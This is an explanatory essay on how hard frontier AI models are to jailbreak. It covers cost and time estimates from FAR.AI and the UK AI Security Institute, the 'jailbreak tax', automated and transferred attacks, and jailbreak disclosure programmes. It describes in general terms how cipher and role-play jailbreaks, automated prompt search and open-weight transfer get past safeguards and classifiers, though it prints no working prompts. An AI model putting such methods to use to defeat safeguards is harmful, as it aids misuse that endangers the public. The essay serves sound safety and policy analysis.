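*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts a price on the random search that Timm and colleagues ran. It estimates how much an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak for each of four closed models. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost less than $300. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

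The $14,000 is a lower limit inferred from a failed search, so nobody knows the real price. All the figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which a beginner would have to build or find. But some of the techniques the software combined came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

FAR.AI argues that the weakest available model largely determines how safe everybody is, because an attacker refused by one chatbot will probably try another. That is true of any task the weaker model can do, but for a task that only the strongest models can do, the attacker still has to get past their safeguards.

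### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, measures the difficulty of an attack by how long it takes experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the people who simulate attacks), describes what seems to be the same change, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

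Most other subjects saw no such improvement. According to Davies, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so more capable models weren't much safer. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, which fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

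Defences have had less success against requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had identified, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

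The next model, GPT-5.6, did not clearly take longer to jailbreak. OpenAI released a safety document, called a system card, with the model. According to a summary of it by Penligent, a security company, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

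OpenAI's own tests also suggest that biology is better protected. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, while the institute found several. These results are compatible because FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques and tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses the institute found, whereas the institute's specialists could invent new attacks. Someone who can only copy public techniques would probably fail against this model, but a specialist might succeed in a day or so.

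The hours are hard to compare with the 1,736 or so that people spent attacking Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Those people attacked different safeguards and probably had less inside information than the institute. When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards and models with some guardrails removed. The institute could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and have parts of the system switched off. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let private testing companies see how its classifiers labelled each attempt.

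An outsider would get much less feedback and could lose an account for trying, so the same attack would probably take longer. But some of the institute's effort is automated rather than skilled manual work. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), when a model refuses a request, the red team uses its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until one works.

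### Attacks that need many answers

OpenAI's safeguards can be useful even if they let some harmful answers through. The company assumes that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially.

Suppose an attack gets past the safeguards 90% of the time and the project takes 50 steps. The chance of getting through all of them without a refusal is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a refusal forced the attacker to start again, the project would take almost 200 attempts on average. But if the attacker could retry the step that failed, it would take only about 56 requests. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on refusals having lasting consequences, such as a banned account.

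A universal jailbreak removes much of this difficulty because the attacker can use it at every step. OpenAI therefore searched for such jailbreaks with automated methods, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 data-centre chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions each. With the safeguards active, an attacker using this jailbreak completed 10.0% of the tasks, but none after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

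The zero applies only to that attack. Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on known attacks often fail against new ones. OpenAI considers it likely that any model has some universal jailbreaks.

### The jailbreak tax

Getting past the safeguards may not be enough if the attack makes the model less competent. This loss of ability is called the jailbreak tax. If *a* is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and *b* is its accuracy with one, then:

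jailbreak tax = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*

If a jailbreak lowers a model's score from 80% to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its original score. The tax can be high when the jailbreak makes the model decode a cipher or follow a long set of odd instructions while it works on the problem. The attack that cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% had a tax of 57%.

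Developers could hope that better safeguards would force attackers to use more elaborate jailbreaks that also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic researchers tested this in May 2026 for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, from Anthropic's reward programme, British and American government testers, and published research. They applied the jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions, tried ten ways of asking each question, and kept the best result for each jailbreak.

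The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at maximum effort, partly because larger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. For jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play, the tax on the larger models was less than 10%.

The tax was higher for problems that took more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needed the most reasoning of the five question sets, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tested knowledge. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to carry a higher tax. The researchers call the link with reasoning suggestive, because they had only five sets, which also differed in other ways.

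An automated attack has also evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers almost every time, with little loss of ability.

OpenAI's results are similar. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a drop of less than 1%. Because the jailbreak hardly weakened the model, stopping the attack depended entirely on the safeguards.

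Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave an agent task to a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals, and a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. But a skilled attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces performance least, while a beginner who copies whatever is available may end up with a worse one.

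Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than completing a real project, so the 7.7% may underestimate what an attacker would lose in practice. Anthropic's researchers still advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. For novices, a low tax removes an accidental obstacle. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that plausible wrong answers might deter them more than refusals would, but a strong model under a simple jailbreak will give fewer wrong answers.

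### How expert attacks could become easy again

A novice may be able to paste in a jailbreak within seconds, even if an expert spent days developing it. Image attacks became similarly easy to reuse once libraries such as CleverHans implemented the mathematics.

Software can do some of the expert's work. Shukla and colleagues had already automated the choice among 70 known jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's search combined techniques without a person choosing them. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, describes training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many attacks and learns from those that succeed.

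But automation doesn't make every attack cheap. OpenAI's search would have cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour. A large company or a government could pay that, but an amateur couldn't. The greater risk to ordinary users is that somebody with resources runs such a search once and shares the result. FAR.AI also kept some of its attacks out of its tests, so outsiders don't have the best tools that professional testers use.

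Attackers could save money by developing jailbreaks on small open-weight models, where they can test as much as they like without risking an account ban. The CyberScoop interview describes jailbreaks that transferred directly from such models to leading ones. Measured results are mixed. The computed injections that Hofer and colleagues built on a small Qwen model rarely worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the DeepSeek prompt transferred perfectly to the DeepSeek model's successor. Transfer seems to depend heavily on how similar the two models and their safeguards are.

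People can also teach one another. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking to help them repair weapons and design explosives. The report doesn't show that the group can get past the best safeguards, but it may not need to if a weaker model can answer its questions.

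The developer of a closed model can block a published jailbreak for every user at once, but a jailbreak for an open-weight model may work for as long as people keep using the old copies. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to deal with, because publishing it after one company has fixed the problem could still help people attack the others.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore have good reason to tell developers before telling the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute support programmes that reward such reports. Both bodies compare these programmes to the ones that help companies find flaws in ordinary software.

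In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. It was unclear whether a participant could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

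Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. It doesn't pay. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government restricted Fable 5, and they want the same rules for other subjects.

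Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI provides, along with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

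Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. In July 2026 a security researcher and people from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute in the US described several ways round the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on December 5, the researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. This is only one side's account, but if it is right, a known weakness has survived for about five months at one of the companies with the best test results.

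Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has a flaw that needs fixing. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The public had no neutral body to ask which side was right.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and allow publication after a limited delay. Ordinary software has had something like this since 1988, when the Software Engineering Institute began coordinating reports of security flaws. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, but companies don't have to respond to it.

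### Anthropic delays new releases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of people misusing an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei writes that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it found were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

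A jailbreak can do more damage with a more capable model, so the same level of protection may be acceptable for one model and too low for the next. If a stronger model could help with a much more serious attack, defences that take an expert a few hours to break might no longer be enough. The pause therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers had become worse.

Delaying a release costs Anthropic money, which makes its admission more believable. But Amodei also uses the essay to argue for new laws, and he hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example. He prefers rules that would stop developers from training and releasing new models until they have built matching safeguards, and suggests that Congress could let a federal AI centre decide when such a pause is necessary.
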